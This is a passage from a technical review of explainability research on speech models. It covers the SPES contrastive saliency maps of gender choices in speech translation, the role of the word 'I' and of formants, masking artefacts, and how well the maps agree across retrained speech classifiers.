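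Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) had already developed SPES (Spectrogram Perturbation for Explainable Speech-to-text Generation), a method for making ordinary saliency maps for models that turn speech into text. SPES first divides the spectrogram into small segments, using an image-processing algorithm that groups neighbouring points of similar energy, so the borders tend to follow shapes such as formants. Conti and colleagues divide each spectrogram three times, into up to 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 segments, so that neighbouring areas sometimes disappear together and sometimes separately.

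The software then masks a random half or so of the segments, runs the model on the rest, and repeats this 20,000 times. A segment's score is the average effect on the output over the roughly 10,000 runs in which that segment was masked. About half of the other segments are masked in each of those runs too, so every average also includes a large effect from masking them. Over so many runs, this shared effect averages out to nearly the same amount for every segment, and the small differences that remain distinguish one segment from another.

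SPES measures the effect of a mask by comparing the model's probabilities for every possible next piece of text before and after masking. The maps became less faithful when Fucci and colleagues used only the probability of the piece the model had chosen. Their deletion test for translation into German summarised the decline in a standard quality score as one number, which is lower when quality falls sooner. The full comparison gave 2.34 and the simpler one 4.76. An earlier method, which hides the spectrogram under noise except in random bubbles, gave 10.85. A contrastive map must lose some of the full comparison's advantage, because it uses the probabilities of only two words.

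SPES's ordinary maps also match what phoneticians know about speech. For the word "so", the scores were high at frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where the hiss of the "s" has its energy. For "no", they peaked near 300 hertz, where an "n" has its low murmur. A model needs these sounds to recognise the words.

SPES masks the sound but leaves the translation written so far unchanged. It can make a separate map of those earlier words, but Conti and colleagues present contrastive maps of the sound only. This omission matters when the earlier words already settle the gender. In one of their Italian examples, the translation reads "ero la classica studentessa asiatica" (I was the classic Asian student). By the time the decoder reaches "studentessa", it has already produced a feminine article and a feminine adjective, which may explain the feminine ending better than anything in the recording.

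### The probability of a whole word

To compare two words, the software needs a probability for each, but translation models generate text in fragments that can be shorter than a word. The model generates "studentessa" (a female student) as "studente" followed by "ssa", while the masculine form is the single fragment "studente".

The usual remedy is to multiply the probabilities of a word's fragments. In the example above, this gives 0.899 for "studentessa" and 0.908 for "studente". These add up to 1.807, even though the model can write only one word in that place. The second figure is too high because it is the probability of the fragment "studente", which includes all the cases in which "ssa" follows.

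Conti and colleagues therefore add a correction that other researchers had worked out for language models:

probability of a word = (product of the probabilities of its fragments) × (probability that a new word or punctuation mark comes next) ÷ (probability that a new word starts where this one does)

The correction lowers the masculine form's score from 0.908 to 0.004. Without it, the word the model did not write would have scored slightly higher than the one it wrote. There were fewer than ten such reversals in the whole dataset, and the correction made no significant difference to the flip rate in any of the three languages.

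### Three ways to score a region

Conti and colleagues compare three scores. In the formulas, p is a word's probability for the full recording and p′ its probability after masking.

- Base score: p(target) − p′(target)
- Difference score: [p(target) − p′(target)] − [p(foil) − p′(foil)]
- Ratio score: p(target) ÷ [p(target) + p(foil)] − p′(target) ÷ [p′(target) + p′(foil)]

The base score produces an ordinary map. Researchers who explain language models typically use the difference score to make a contrastive map. The ratio score, which Jacovi and colleagues introduced for a different purpose, measures how much masking reduces the target's share of the two words' combined probability.

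Suppose the model gives "curiosa" a probability of 0.9 and "curioso" only 0.001. The table shows invented results for masking two regions of the recording.

| Region masked | Probability of "curiosa" | Probability of "curioso" | Base score | Difference score | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.001 | – | – | – |
| A | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.6 | 0.599 | about 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.599 | 0.33 |

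Only region B affects the choice between the feminine and masculine endings. Removing region A cuts the probabilities of both forms of "curious" to about a third of their original values, so the feminine form remains roughly a thousand times as likely as the masculine. Without region B, the model still translates "curious" but splits the probability much more evenly between the two genders.

The base score ranks A first. The difference score is 0.599 for both regions. For A, the target's probability falls by 0.6 and the foil's, already near zero, barely changes. For B, the target's probability falls by 0.3 and the foil's rises by 0.299. The ratio score is zero for A because the feminine form's share stays at 99.9 per cent, and 0.33 for B because the share falls from 99.9 to 66.7 per cent.

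When a model strongly favours one form, most masks behave like A. The foil's probability starts near zero and stays there, so the difference score is almost the same as the base score. On the French data, maps made with the difference score had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary maps, compared with 0.33 for maps made with the ratio score. Across all the models and languages, the correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 for the difference score and from 0.29 to 0.43 for the ratio score. Subtraction therefore adds very little to an ordinary map in this task. The ratio score's lower correlation does not by itself make its maps better, since random scores would have a correlation near zero.

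The ratio score has weaknesses too. Suppose that removing a region C makes the probabilities of "curiosa" and "curioso" both drop to 0.0002. The feminine form's share is then a half and the ratio score is 0.50, higher than B's, even though the model is now very unlikely to write either form. The score is also insensitive to changes that leave one form far more probable than the other. If a mask raised the foil from 0.001 to 0.01 and left the target at 0.9, the odds in favour of the feminine form would fall from 900:1 to 90:1, but the score would be only 0.01. Whether these cases are common enough to spoil the maps depends on how the model behaves with half of its input missing, so the formula had to be tested.

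### Deleting the marked sound and translating again

A classifier always returns one of its labels, but a translation model with damaged input can produce a translation that contains neither of the two gendered forms. Conti and colleagues therefore use two measures in their deletion test, which deletes input in steps and has the model translate again after each one. Coverage is the share of cases in which the new translation still contains one of the two forms. The flip rate, in this test, is the share of those cases in which the foil has replaced the target. Deletion guided by a good contrastive map should produce many flips and keep coverage high, because it should spare the evidence for the word itself.

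With the difference score, coverage on the French data fell below 20 per cent after Conti and colleagues deleted 2 per cent of the spectrogram. With the ratio score, it was still above 30 per cent after they deleted 20 per cent. The difference score had evidently marked the sounds the model needs to recognise the word, as an ordinary map would. This is the most convincing result in the study because the two maps came from the same model and the same kind of mask and differed only in the formula.

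The flip rate depended heavily on gender. After the top 5 per cent was deleted, more than 70 per cent of the French feminine words still present had become masculine. For masculine words the rate levelled off at about 30 per cent. The Transformer behaved similarly in Italian and Spanish, where more than 60 per cent of feminine words flipped after 5 per cent deletion and the rate for masculine words never rose much above 40 per cent. In the Conformers the rates for the two genders were closer, both between 30 and 60 per cent after 10 per cent deletion. A larger Conformer with 133 million parameters, trained on more data for Spanish, reached about 50 per cent for feminine words and a little over 40 per cent for masculine ones.

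The high feminine flip rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may write masculine forms whenever the voice is unclear. Damage anywhere in the recording would then turn some feminine words into masculine ones. Conti and colleagues compared their scoring formulas with one another but did not report a flip rate for randomly deleted sound. Flips from masculine to feminine are harder to explain this way, because a model that defaults to the masculine would not be expected to switch to the feminine when its input gets worse. There were fewer of these flips, but they are better evidence that the maps find sounds that influence the choice.

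### What the maps marked: the word "I"

In a follow-up, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) used the ratio-based maps to find out what in the recording leads a model to a feminine or masculine form. Looking through the maps by eye, they noticed that the highlighted moment was often the word "I", even when the gendered word came much later. The researchers were reading maps they had made themselves, and neither study tested whether anyone else could read them.

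To check the impression, they used software that finds where each word begins and ends in a recording, and gave each word the highest score within its time span. They confined most of the analysis to cases in which deleting between 1 and 20 per cent of the spectrogram had flipped the gender, because they then knew that the marked sound affected the choice. The table shows how many words flipped, and how often the top-scored word in the flipped cases was "I" or any word for the speaker, including "my", "me" and "myself".

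| Model and language | Feminine words flipped | Masculine words flipped | All words flipped | "I" scored highest | Any word for the speaker scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Spanish | 60.8% | 19.2% | 40.7% | 38.0% | 45.2% |
| Transformer, French | 66.7% | 24.9% | 46.8% | 36.1% | 43.4% |
| Transformer, Italian | 52.2% | 21.1% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Conformer, Spanish | 47.5% | 33.6% | 41.1% | 12.4% | 18.3% |
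| Conformer, French | 51.0% | 37.6% | 44.9% | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Conformer, Italian | 44.7% | 41.3% | 43.0% | 16.5% | 19.5% |

In a twenty-word sentence with a single "I", a random choice would land on it one time in twenty, and the Transformer's figures are far above that. They may even be too low. "Was", "and" and "when" also often ranked at the top, but Conti and colleagues found that these words usually stood next to an "I" and had probably been given its score through small timing errors. Using the highest score within each word also favours long words, since they contain more points that could score highly, and "I" is among the shortest words in English.

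Conti and colleagues explain the pattern by coreference, the link between different words that refer to the same person. In a written text, a translation model can use an earlier "she" to determine the gender of "student". They argue that in speech, the speaker's voice turns the neutral word "I" into a similar marker, which the model uses to choose a gender for "curious".

The maps show only where the useful sound is, so this account is attractive but not the only possible one. The word "I" consists entirely of a vowel, and vowels carry pitch and formants clearly. It also tends to come early in a sentence. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) reports that information about the speaker's gender is found mainly in the early positions of the models' internal representations. A model that sampled the voice near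 the start would therefore often appear to rely on "I". Testing sentences in which "I" comes late would help to separate these explanations, as would comparing "I" with other short words made up mostly of vowels.

Conti and colleagues offer further evidence that "I" affects the choice of gender. In the Transformer, words for the speaker scored highest more often in the flipped cases than in all cases, for example 53.8 against 42.0 per cent in Italian. But they produced the flips by deleting the highest-scored areas, which could include several words. A more direct test would compare deleting "I" alone with deleting another word of the same length. The pattern also did not hold for the Italian Conformer, where the share was slightly lower in the flipped cases, at 19.5 against 20.1 per cent.

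### Formants and pitch

To test whether translation models use pitch to choose a gender, Conti and colleagues took the highest score in each frequency band over the whole recording and averaged the results over all the flipped words. The scores were highest between 350 and 2,500 hertz, the range of the first two formants, rather than between 80 and 350 hertz, where pitch lies. Engineers had generally assumed that the models use pitch, because women's voices are higher on average.

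Two peaks stood out, at frequencies that depended on the word's gender. On the Italian data, they lay at roughly 500 to 900 and 1,200 to 1,600 hertz for masculine words, and at 800 to 1,100 and 1,400 to 1,800 hertz for feminine words. Formants are similarly higher in typical female voices than in typical male voices. The general pattern of more weight on formants than on pitch held for both types of model and all three languages. It may depend on the task, because a network described later, which told male from female speakers in recordings of spoken digits, relied more on low frequencies.

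The maps do not rule out pitch as a cue. The deleted area included at least part of the pitch range in 99.9 per cent of the Transformer's flipped cases and 99.8 per cent of the Conformers'. The marked areas tend to be brief and to span much of the voice's frequency range at the moment the speaker says "I". Deleting such an area removes pitch and formants together, so we cannot tell from a flip which of them mattered.

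Pitch also affects the spectrogram at higher frequencies, because it sets the spacing of the stripes that run through the formant range. The spectrograms in these studies blur the higher stripes, but a high score at 600 hertz could still reflect their spacing as well as a formant. Raising a speaker's pitch while keeping the formants fixed, and then shifting the formants while keeping the pitch fixed, would separate the two effects better than a map can.

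The practical conclusion Conti and colleagues draw does not depend on all of this. Some engineers have tried to make speech systems fairer by altering the pitch of recordings. If models take gender information from much of the frequency range, changing pitch alone will probably not remove it.

### The cases that did not flip

The findings about "I" and the formants come mainly from cases in which deletion flipped the gender. These were 37 to 47 per cent of the total, and the findings may not hold for the rest. In those other cases, the model kept its choice or stopped writing either form, even when Conti and colleagues had deleted a fifth of the spectrogram. The evidence may have been too spread out to delete this way, the choice may have come from the text already written, or the map may have been wrong.

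The 37 to 47 per cent can't be compared directly with the earlier study's flip rate of over 70 per cent, because the denominators differ. The earlier rate is a share of the French feminine words that were still present, in either gender form, after 5 per cent deletion. The later figures are shares of all the words, of both genders, including those that disappeared from the translation.

To see how much this matters, suppose that 60 of 100 feminine words and 60 of 100 masculine words are still present in one of their two forms after deletion. If 42 of those 60 feminine words have flipped, the feminine flip rate is 70 per cent. If 18 of the 60 masculine words have flipped, the masculine rate is 30 per cent. Together, the 60 flipped words are 30 per cent of the original 200. The later study also counted a flip at any step between 1 and 20 per cent deletion, which raises its figures further.

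The samples may differ too. The earlier study analysed 975 French words for the Transformer and the later one 355, although both describe selecting words in much the same way. The overall figures in the later study fit two groups of about equal size, whereas the Transformer wrote 152 feminine and 205 masculine forms in Italian. The columns for each gender may therefore sort words by the speaker's gender rather than by the form the model wrote. This would change little for the Transformer. But the Conformers wrote a masculine form for about half or more of the words spoken by women, so the two ways of sorting could give quite different results for them.

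### A mask is also a sound

All these results depend on how a model responds to a recording with pieces missing. SPES masks a segment by setting its values to zero, which represents the recording's average energy rather than silence or any sound a speaker would produce. Fucci and colleagues defend this choice in *SPES* on the grounds that many speech models, including theirs, are trained with SpecAugment, which sets random parts of spectrograms to zero, so the masks should at least partly resemble their training data.

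A recent experiment with sound classifiers supports this argument only in part. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, masked 1,100 clips with silence, each clip's average energy or noise. None of these fillings was neutral. When silence covered the whole clip, two of the three classifiers gave their highest score to "silence" and the third to "music". When the average energy covered it, one classifier detected mains hum in 857 of the clips.

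Partial masks caused a further problem. As more of a clip was masked, between 41 and 77 per cent of the movement in the output was towards labels that fitted neither the full clip nor the empty one. In two of the three classifiers this was worst when about half the clip was masked, which is the proportion that SPES masks. Training with SpecAugment made one classifier's response to silent masks considerably more stable but hardly changed its response to the other two fillings.

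By analogy, a translation model trained with SpecAugment should cope better with SPES's masks than one trained without it, since both methods set values to zero. But SpecAugment usually hides a few whole strips of time or frequency, while SPES hides over a thousand scattered patches at once. The ratio score may offer some protection, because a disturbance that affects both forms equally leaves the target's share unchanged, but a disturbance that favours the masculine form would still change it.

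The choice of what replaces the sound also matters in larger models. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) reports an experiment with MiniCPM-o 4.5, a language model that takes in sound and video. For words that named the subject of a sentence, replacing the sound with silence raised the model's score for the word by 1.20 on average, while replacing it with white noise lowered the score by 2.15. An experimenter who used only one of these replacements would not see that the direction of the effect depends on which one is used.

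### Is the masculine a default?

Conti and colleagues suggest that feminine words flip much more readily than masculine ones in the Transformer because the model writes masculine forms unless it detects evidence for a feminine one. Deleting the evidence for "curiosa" would then produce "curioso". The reverse flip would be harder, because "curioso" may not depend on any particular sound that could be deleted, and deletion cannot add the sound of a woman's voice. Such a default is likely because the training data contain twice as many male speakers as female ones.

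In the first study they called this a conjecture that needed testing. In the follow-up, Conti and colleagues tested part of it. They replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder received no information about the recording, and measured how it divided its probability between the two forms. On average, the Transformer's decoder gave the masculine form 73 to 81 per cent of that probability, depending on the language. Even for words that the complete model had put in the feminine, the masculine share was 58 to 71 per cent.

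The sound often overrode this preference. In one Italian example, the decoder alone gave the masculine "diventato" (become) a probability of 85 per cent, but the complete model gave the feminine "diventata" 99 per cent. Deleting the 2 per cent of the spectrogram ranked highest in the saliency map changed the word back to the masculine.

Between 86 and 92 per cent of the feminine forms the Transformer produced were the rarer form of that word in the training data, so it was not simply repeating each word's more common form. It seems to have learned a general bias towards the masculine, which the speaker's voice can overcome.

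The Conformers' decoders had a weaker preference for the masculine, at 63 to 64 per cent, but their preferences correlated more strongly with those of the complete models (0.62 to 0.65, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the Transformer). The weaker masculine preference would explain why feminine and masculine words flip at more similar rates in the Conformers.

The measurements make the default account more credible but do not prove it. They show which gender the decoder favors without acoustic information, and an encoder output of all zeros is itself an unusual input. They do not rule out that acoustic evidence led the model to write a particular masculine word. Deletion flipped about a fifth to a quarter of masculine words in the Transformer and more than a third in the Conformers, so a default cannot fully explain the masculine words. Converting a man's recording into a woman's voice while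 keeping the words would be a stronger test. If the masculine is a default, the added evidence should turn most of the masculine words feminine.

### Newer translation systems

The models in both studies are small by current standards. Conti and colleagues chose them because their training data are public and, in the Transformer's case, because that model handles gender well. Both studies also explain only one trained copy of each model, and later experiments with speech classifiers show that retraining the same network can change its maps.

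Many newer systems join a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter, a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the text model accepts. In a 2025 study of how models represent gender, Fucci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect the speaker's gender from the representations inside three systems: the Transformer that Conti and colleagues later explained, and SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, which are newer and use adapters. On sentences in which speakers refer to themselves, the classifier scored between 93 and 96 out of 100 for the Transformer. For the two newer systems, it averaged 68 and 90 before the adapter but scored between 52 and 62 after it, not far above guessing.

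Across the three systems and three languages, how easily gender could be detected inside a model almost perfectly predicted how accurately it translated gendered words. SeamlessM4T wrote the correct form for 14 per cent of feminine words and 90 per cent of masculine words. These figures add up to 104, close to the 100 expected from a system that ignores the voice. ZeroSwot was correct for 51 per cent of feminine words and 75 per cent of masculine words, which add up to 126.

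In a system like SeamlessM4T, a contrastive map of the sound would have few real effects to show. It would still highlight some segments, because the software ranks them however small their effects, and a reader could mistake the brightest patch for the cause of the choice. A low flip rate would be a sign of this problem. The finding about "I" may therefore be specific to a type of model that handles gender unusually well.

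*Hearing to Translate* (2025) compares 22 translation systems and finds that most translate men and women about equally well. Two of the speech language models (large text models extended to take in sound), Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, show large gaps. In systems that first transcribe the speech and then translate the text, the size of the gap depends on the text model, which suggests that the bias comes mainly from that model.

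A model may represent the speaker's gender without using it. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) examines speech language models that grade translations. A classifier could recover the speaker's gender from these models' internal representations, but the grades did not depend on it. A contrastive map with a deletion test is better suited than a classifier to checking whether a model uses gender, because the test measures how the output changes when the evidence highlighted by the map is removed. Conti and colleagues list speech language models among the systems that future work should examine.

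Conti and colleagues presented the follow-up in May 2026 at LREC, a conference on language resources. It appears to be the only published application of the method so far, and lead researcher Lina Conti's staff page at Fondazione Bruno Kessler lists no later one. Some related work looks for explanations inside the model instead of in the spectrogram. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) starts from a similar contrast between two possible answers of an audio-language model and traces the result to features inside the network. It compares the answers by their log-odds, which would reflect the drop from 900:1 to 90:1 that barely changes the ratio score.

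Conti and colleagues suggest several other choices that their maps could explain, such as between "plain" and "plane" in a transcript, or between the formal "vous" and the informal "tu" in French. The first would be a useful check on the method because the two words sound the same. The evidence has to lie elsewhere in the sentence, so a map that highlighted the ambiguous word would be suspect.

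## Speech classifiers trained nine times: do the maps agree?

The maps of gender in speech translation each came from a single trained copy of a model, so they cannot show how much a map depends on the copy used. In May 2025, Shen and colleagues tested this with ordinary saliency maps of speech classifiers. They trained nine copies of a classifier for each task, made maps of the same clips with all nine, and measured how much the maps overlapped.

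The copies differ because the training software picks random starting values for new layers and shuffles the training examples. A number called the random seed determines both. Shen and colleagues started every copy from wav2vec2, a network that had already learned general patterns from unlabelled speech, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labelled clips with a different seed each time. They froze the early layers, which turn the waveform into a sequence of internal features, so all nine copies processed a recording identically up to that point.

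Two of the three tasks used 12,040 recordings by 40 speakers from Common Voice, a public collection of speech. In one, the model identified the speaker's self-reported gender, and in the other it identified the speaker. The third task, intent classification, used spoken commands to household devices, and the model had to identify the action, object and location. Shen and colleagues expected intent to depend mostly on particular words, and gender and speaker identity on the sound of the voice. Average accuracy was 99.0 per cent for speaker identity, 99.9 per cent for gender and at least 99.7 per cent for each part of the intent.

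### Measuring the overlap

Shen and colleagues call their measure inter-seed agreement. For one clip and two copies of the model, it is

agreement = number of parts in the top 20 per cent of both maps ÷ number of parts in the top 20 per cent of one map

Averaging over the test clips gives one score for each pair of copies. Nine copies form 36 pairs, and Shen and colleagues report the median and spread of their scores. The scores are not independent, because each copy belongs to eight pairs, so one unusual copy can lower eight scores.

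Suppose a clip has ten parts, so the top 20 per cent is two parts. If one map ranks parts 3 and 7 highest and the other ranks parts 3 and 8 highest, they share one part out of two and the agreement is 0.5. If the scores in both maps are shuffled, each of the first map's top two parts has a two-in-ten chance of being in the second map's top two. The maps then share an average of 0.4 parts out of two, which is an agreement of 0.2. The same reasoning applies to longer clips, so chance agreement is about 0.2 and a score of 0.6 is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

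### Four methods and three kinds of input

The four methods were Integrated Gradients, LIME, Feature Ablation and the plain gradient, which the software calls Saliency. Shen and colleagues applied each to the waveform, the spectrogram and the embedding, which is the output of the frozen layers. Because wav2vec2 takes a waveform as input, they added a step before it that converts a spectrogram back into a waveform. Each second of the waveform contains 16,000 values, and masking them one by one would have taken too long, so LIME and Feature Ablation masked 10 milliseconds of it at a time.

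| How the scores were made | Intent | Gender and speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Short time-spans, no averaging | Below 0.6 | Mostly below 0.6; about 0.7 for gender with Integrated Gradients on the embedding |
| Short time-spans, then averaged over each word | Below 0.6 | Much the same pattern as without averaging |
| Whole words masked | Much higher, though less so for location | No consistently reliable combination |

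The choice of method generally mattered more than the type of input. Integrated Gradients was usually the most reliable method, but it scored no higher than 0.5 on most tasks. Only one median was about 0.7, and the values behind it varied widely across the pairs.

Part of this lead may come from how the methods compute scores rather than from anything the copies have in common. Because Integrated Gradients scales each score by the input's distance from a silent baseline, a nearly silent stretch scores close to zero in every copy's map. If half of a clip were silent and two copies' top parts fell at random within the other half, their agreement would be 0.4, twice the shuffled baseline. Feature Ablation also gives silent stretches a score of zero in every copy's map, since silencing them changes nothing. For both methods, a fairer baseline would shuffle scores only among the parts that contain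 speech.

LIME's agreement was barely above chance in most cases, and Shen and colleagues conclude that it is unsuitable for such short time-spans. But LIME's random masks also add noise. A three-second clip cut into 10-millisecond spans has 300 parts to score. Shen and colleagues used the software library Captum but did not report how many masked inputs LIME drew for each clip. Captum's documentation page, *Lime*, lists a default of 25 masked inputs and recommends grouping the input into a small number of parts.

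Evidence from text suggests that such defaults are too low. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) ran Captum's LIME repeatedly on 20 classifiers of news articles averaging 43 words. By their criterion, 50 masked inputs gave stable scores for only one of the 20 models, while 100 were enough for 19. A clip with 300 parts would probably need many more.

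Repeating LIME on one trained classifier would show how much of the disagreement is sampling noise. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) applies this check to document images, comparing rankings from repeated runs in which only the random masks change. If two runs on one speech classifier agreed no better than runs on two classifiers, the training seeds would not explain the disagreement. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Feature Ablation use no random masks, so their disagreements need another explanation.

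### Why masking a word differs from averaging over it

Shen and colleagues averaged the scores within each word and discarded the gaps between words. They were surprised that this did not help, since averaging should smooth out small random differences. On the intent tasks, agreement still did not pass 0.6.

A likely reason is that the short-span scores don't capture the effect of removing a whole word. Silencing 10 milliseconds in the middle of "bedroom" leaves the word easy to recognise, so the model's output hardly changes. If the word lasts half a second, it yields 50 such scores, and their average is also close to zero. But in the example from Pastor and colleagues, silencing all of "bedroom" at once removed almost all of the probability the model gave to the correct location.

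When Shen and colleagues masked whole words from the start, agreement on the intent tasks rose sharply and the type of input mattered less. For a five-word command, the top 20 per cent is a single word, so two maps agree if they pick the same word. Which word mattered is a coarser question than which tenth of a second mattered, but it is often what a reader wants to know. Word masking also makes LIME much easier to apply, because five words can be masked in only 32 combinations.

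*Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), a study of software that detects fake voices, still computes Grad-CAM scores first and then averages them over each phoneme (a single speech sound), making one map for "real" and another for "fake". Shen and colleagues tested neither Grad-CAM nor phonemes, so their result does not settle whether those maps are reliable. It does mean that tidy boundaries around the scores are not evidence of reliability.

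In an experiment with text, saliency maps agreed less when no single word identified a class. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained language models to sort ten-word sentences by whether they contained "John" or "James". Across 100 equally accurate copies, the maps agreed almost perfectly and marked the name. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The models still classified every sentence correctly, but for that class the average correlation between one copy's map and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7.

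This may help explain the lower agreement on location. Shen and colleagues suggest that some commands contain redundant clues to the location. Another possibility is that many commands name no room, so the correct answer is "none" and a map has no word to mark.

### Would nine accurate copies use the same cues?

Low agreement counts against a method only if the nine copies should have the same map. Shen and colleagues assume that copies with the same starting point and consistently high accuracy rely on comparable features. But one copy might tell women from men mainly by pitch and another mainly by formants. Faithful maps of the two copies would then differ, and a method that gave them identical maps would be wrong about at least one.

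Different cues in speech can support similar predictions. In *Speech After Gender* (2024), two systems rated a voice as more feminine as its pitch or resonance rose, and different combinations of pitch and resonance produced similar ratings. The 2025 review *Unifying VXAI* says a method should give the same explanation each time for the same model and input, but not necessarily for different models, because they may reach the same prediction by different reasoning.

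When they published the study at the speech conference Interspeech in August 2025, Shen and colleagues added that their assumption "aligns with" one made by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. The earlier study supports a weaker assumption. Atanasova and colleagues warn that similar predictions do not guarantee similar reasoning, so they also compare the models' internal activity and test whether copies that are more alike inside receive more similar maps. By that test, disagreement between the nine speech classifiers' maps would count against a method only where the classifiers' internal activity was similar.

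Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can still rely on different cues. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019). Accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. The copies had evidently learned different strategies, which the ordinary test did not reveal.

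Shen and colleagues reply that their copies also gave nearly identical answers. They measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Over all test clips, kappa was at least 0.98 for every task. But accuracy was so high that most clips were too easy to reveal differences between the copies. On the clips that at least one copy got wrong, kappa fell to 0.356 for gender, 0.677 for speakers and between 0.520 and 0.602 for the three parts of the intent.

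The figure of 0.356 is weak evidence against the assumption because it rests on very few clips. The gender test set had about 2,400 recordings, so at 99.9 per cent accuracy each copy made two or three errors, or roughly 20 across all nine. Choosing only clips that at least one copy got wrong also lowers kappa, because it leaves out every clip on which all the copies were right. If these clips were evenly split between women and men, kappa would be 0.56 with exactly one copy wrong on each clip and 0.22 with two wrong. The observed figure is therefore consistent with a handful of clips on which one or two copies disagreed with the rest.

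The higher figure for speakers also doesn't mean that those copies were more alike. With 40 possible answers instead of two, chance agreement is much lower, and one or two dissenting copies would give a kappa of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The errors show that the copies were not identical, but they give little information about which cues each copy used on the thousands of clips it got right.

The intent tasks better support Shen and colleagues' conclusion. Word masking showed that the copies largely depended on the same words, yet their maps disagreed when the researchers averaged short-span scores over those words. Differences in the cues the copies used cannot easily explain this, so the short-span scores are probably at fault. This evidence is not conclusive, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change while masking measures the effect of removing a word, and copies could agree on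 one but not the other.

For gender and speaker identity there is no comparable check, and the disagreement could come from the copies, the methods or both. To help tell which, researchers could silence the parts of a recording that one copy's map marks, then run all nine copies on the result. If the maps describe real differences between the copies, silencing those parts should affect that copy more than the others. This would extend the usual deletion test, which checks a map only against the model it came from.

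Studies of text and images also find large differences between copies. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a French language model 200 times to separate news from opinion articles, and made their maps with a deterministic method. Among sets of copies with similar accuracy, the maps correlated at only 0.12 to 0.18 for one text and 0.34 to 0.47 for another. For one article, the maps from two copies mainly highlighted punctuation and conjunctions, while the map from a third highlighted nouns such as "government" and "parties".

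*Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) used images to compare neural networks with a support vector machine, a classifier whose training involves less chance. On the paper's scale, explanations were about 33 per cent consistent across retrained neural networks and 94 per cent for the support vector machine. This suggests that randomness in training causes much of the variation. But the scale is severe, because it depends on how easily a second classifier can identify which copy produced a map. A small systematic difference can therefore count as much as a map that marks another part of the image.

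How much agreement between the maps matters depends on what they are for. Someone checking a decision by one deployed model needs a map that is accurate for that model, even if maps of the other eight differ. A researcher who wants to say how speech models in general recognise gender needs to compare several copies, and Bogaert and colleagues recommend studying the whole distribution of explanations. Users may also notice differences after a model is updated. Müller and colleagues warn that a new version with the same accuracy can come with very different explanations.

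### What redundancy does to a ranking

Shen and colleagues found no reliable maps for models that identify gender or speakers, and they think redundant evidence is the reason. A speaker's voice is present in almost every vowel, so removing one short piece changes little, and the scores become small and noisy.

Redundancy can lower the agreement score even without noise or different cues. In a clip of ten syllables, for example, each syllable might contribute between 0.009 and 0.011 to the output of two copies, so the copies never differ by more than 0.002 on any syllable. But if the first copy relies slightly more on the first two syllables and the second on the last two, their top 20 per cent have nothing in common and the agreement is zero. Both maps would be accurate, and the disagreement would come from ranking syllables that matter almost equally.

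A measure that compares score sizes would show that these two maps are nearly the same. Müller and colleagues computed both kinds of measure on text and tables of numbers, and the two gave very different results in nearly all cases. Shen and colleagues measured only the overlap of the top-ranked parts, so their results cannot distinguish disagreement caused by nearly tied scores from real disagreement.

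Colouring each map relative to its own highest score misleads readers in the same way. If the evidence is spread throughout a clip, an accurate map would be a uniform pale band. Using the same colour scale for every clip would preserve this information, but the maps would often look empty.

### Would a contrast make the maps more reliable?

Shen and colleagues did not test contrastive maps, so we can only infer what their results imply for such maps. The closest evidence comes from gender identification. This task has only two labels, so an ordinary map based on their probabilities is already contrastive. The maps for this task were mostly unreliable.

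With more labels, a contrast could reduce agreement. Suppose a region's true score is 0.30 for the target and 0.28 for the foil, and each measurement may be off by up to 0.05. The difference is 0.02, but its error can be up to 0.10, so noise may determine which label the region appears to favour. Using the same masks for both labels would help if the errors rise and fall together, because subtraction would then cancel much of the noise.

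A contrast should help the maps agree when the two classes differ in only a few words. For "turn up" rather than "turn down", almost everything that matters is in one word, so the maps from nine copies would differ little. The difference between an angry voice and a happy one runs through the whole sentence, which makes that task more like speaker identification. The bar that Zhang and Lim showed to listeners also summed fine-grained scores after they had been computed. If their network were retrained, a different word might well be darkest.

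The gender maps in speech translation probably fall between these cases. Conti and colleagues found evidence concentrated in time, often on the word "I", but spread over many frequencies. Maps from retrained copies might therefore match better in when the evidence occurs than in which frequencies it covers. Shen and colleagues measured agreement only over time and left frequency for future work.

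Any such test would also have to use the same foil for every copy. If the software used each copy's second-ranked emotion instead, one map might contrast "angry" with "happy" and another "angry" with "fearful". The maps could then differ because of their foils, even if the copies and the method were perfectly consistent.

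## Checking audio maps against what the model depends on

Shen and colleagues regard agreement between maps as only a first requirement, since maps that agree can all be wrong. Researchers seldom know what a network relied on in a given recording, so it is hard to check whether a map marks it. The experiments that made this problem widely known used images and tested for signs of failure that can be detected without knowing the correct map.

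### Scrambling the network

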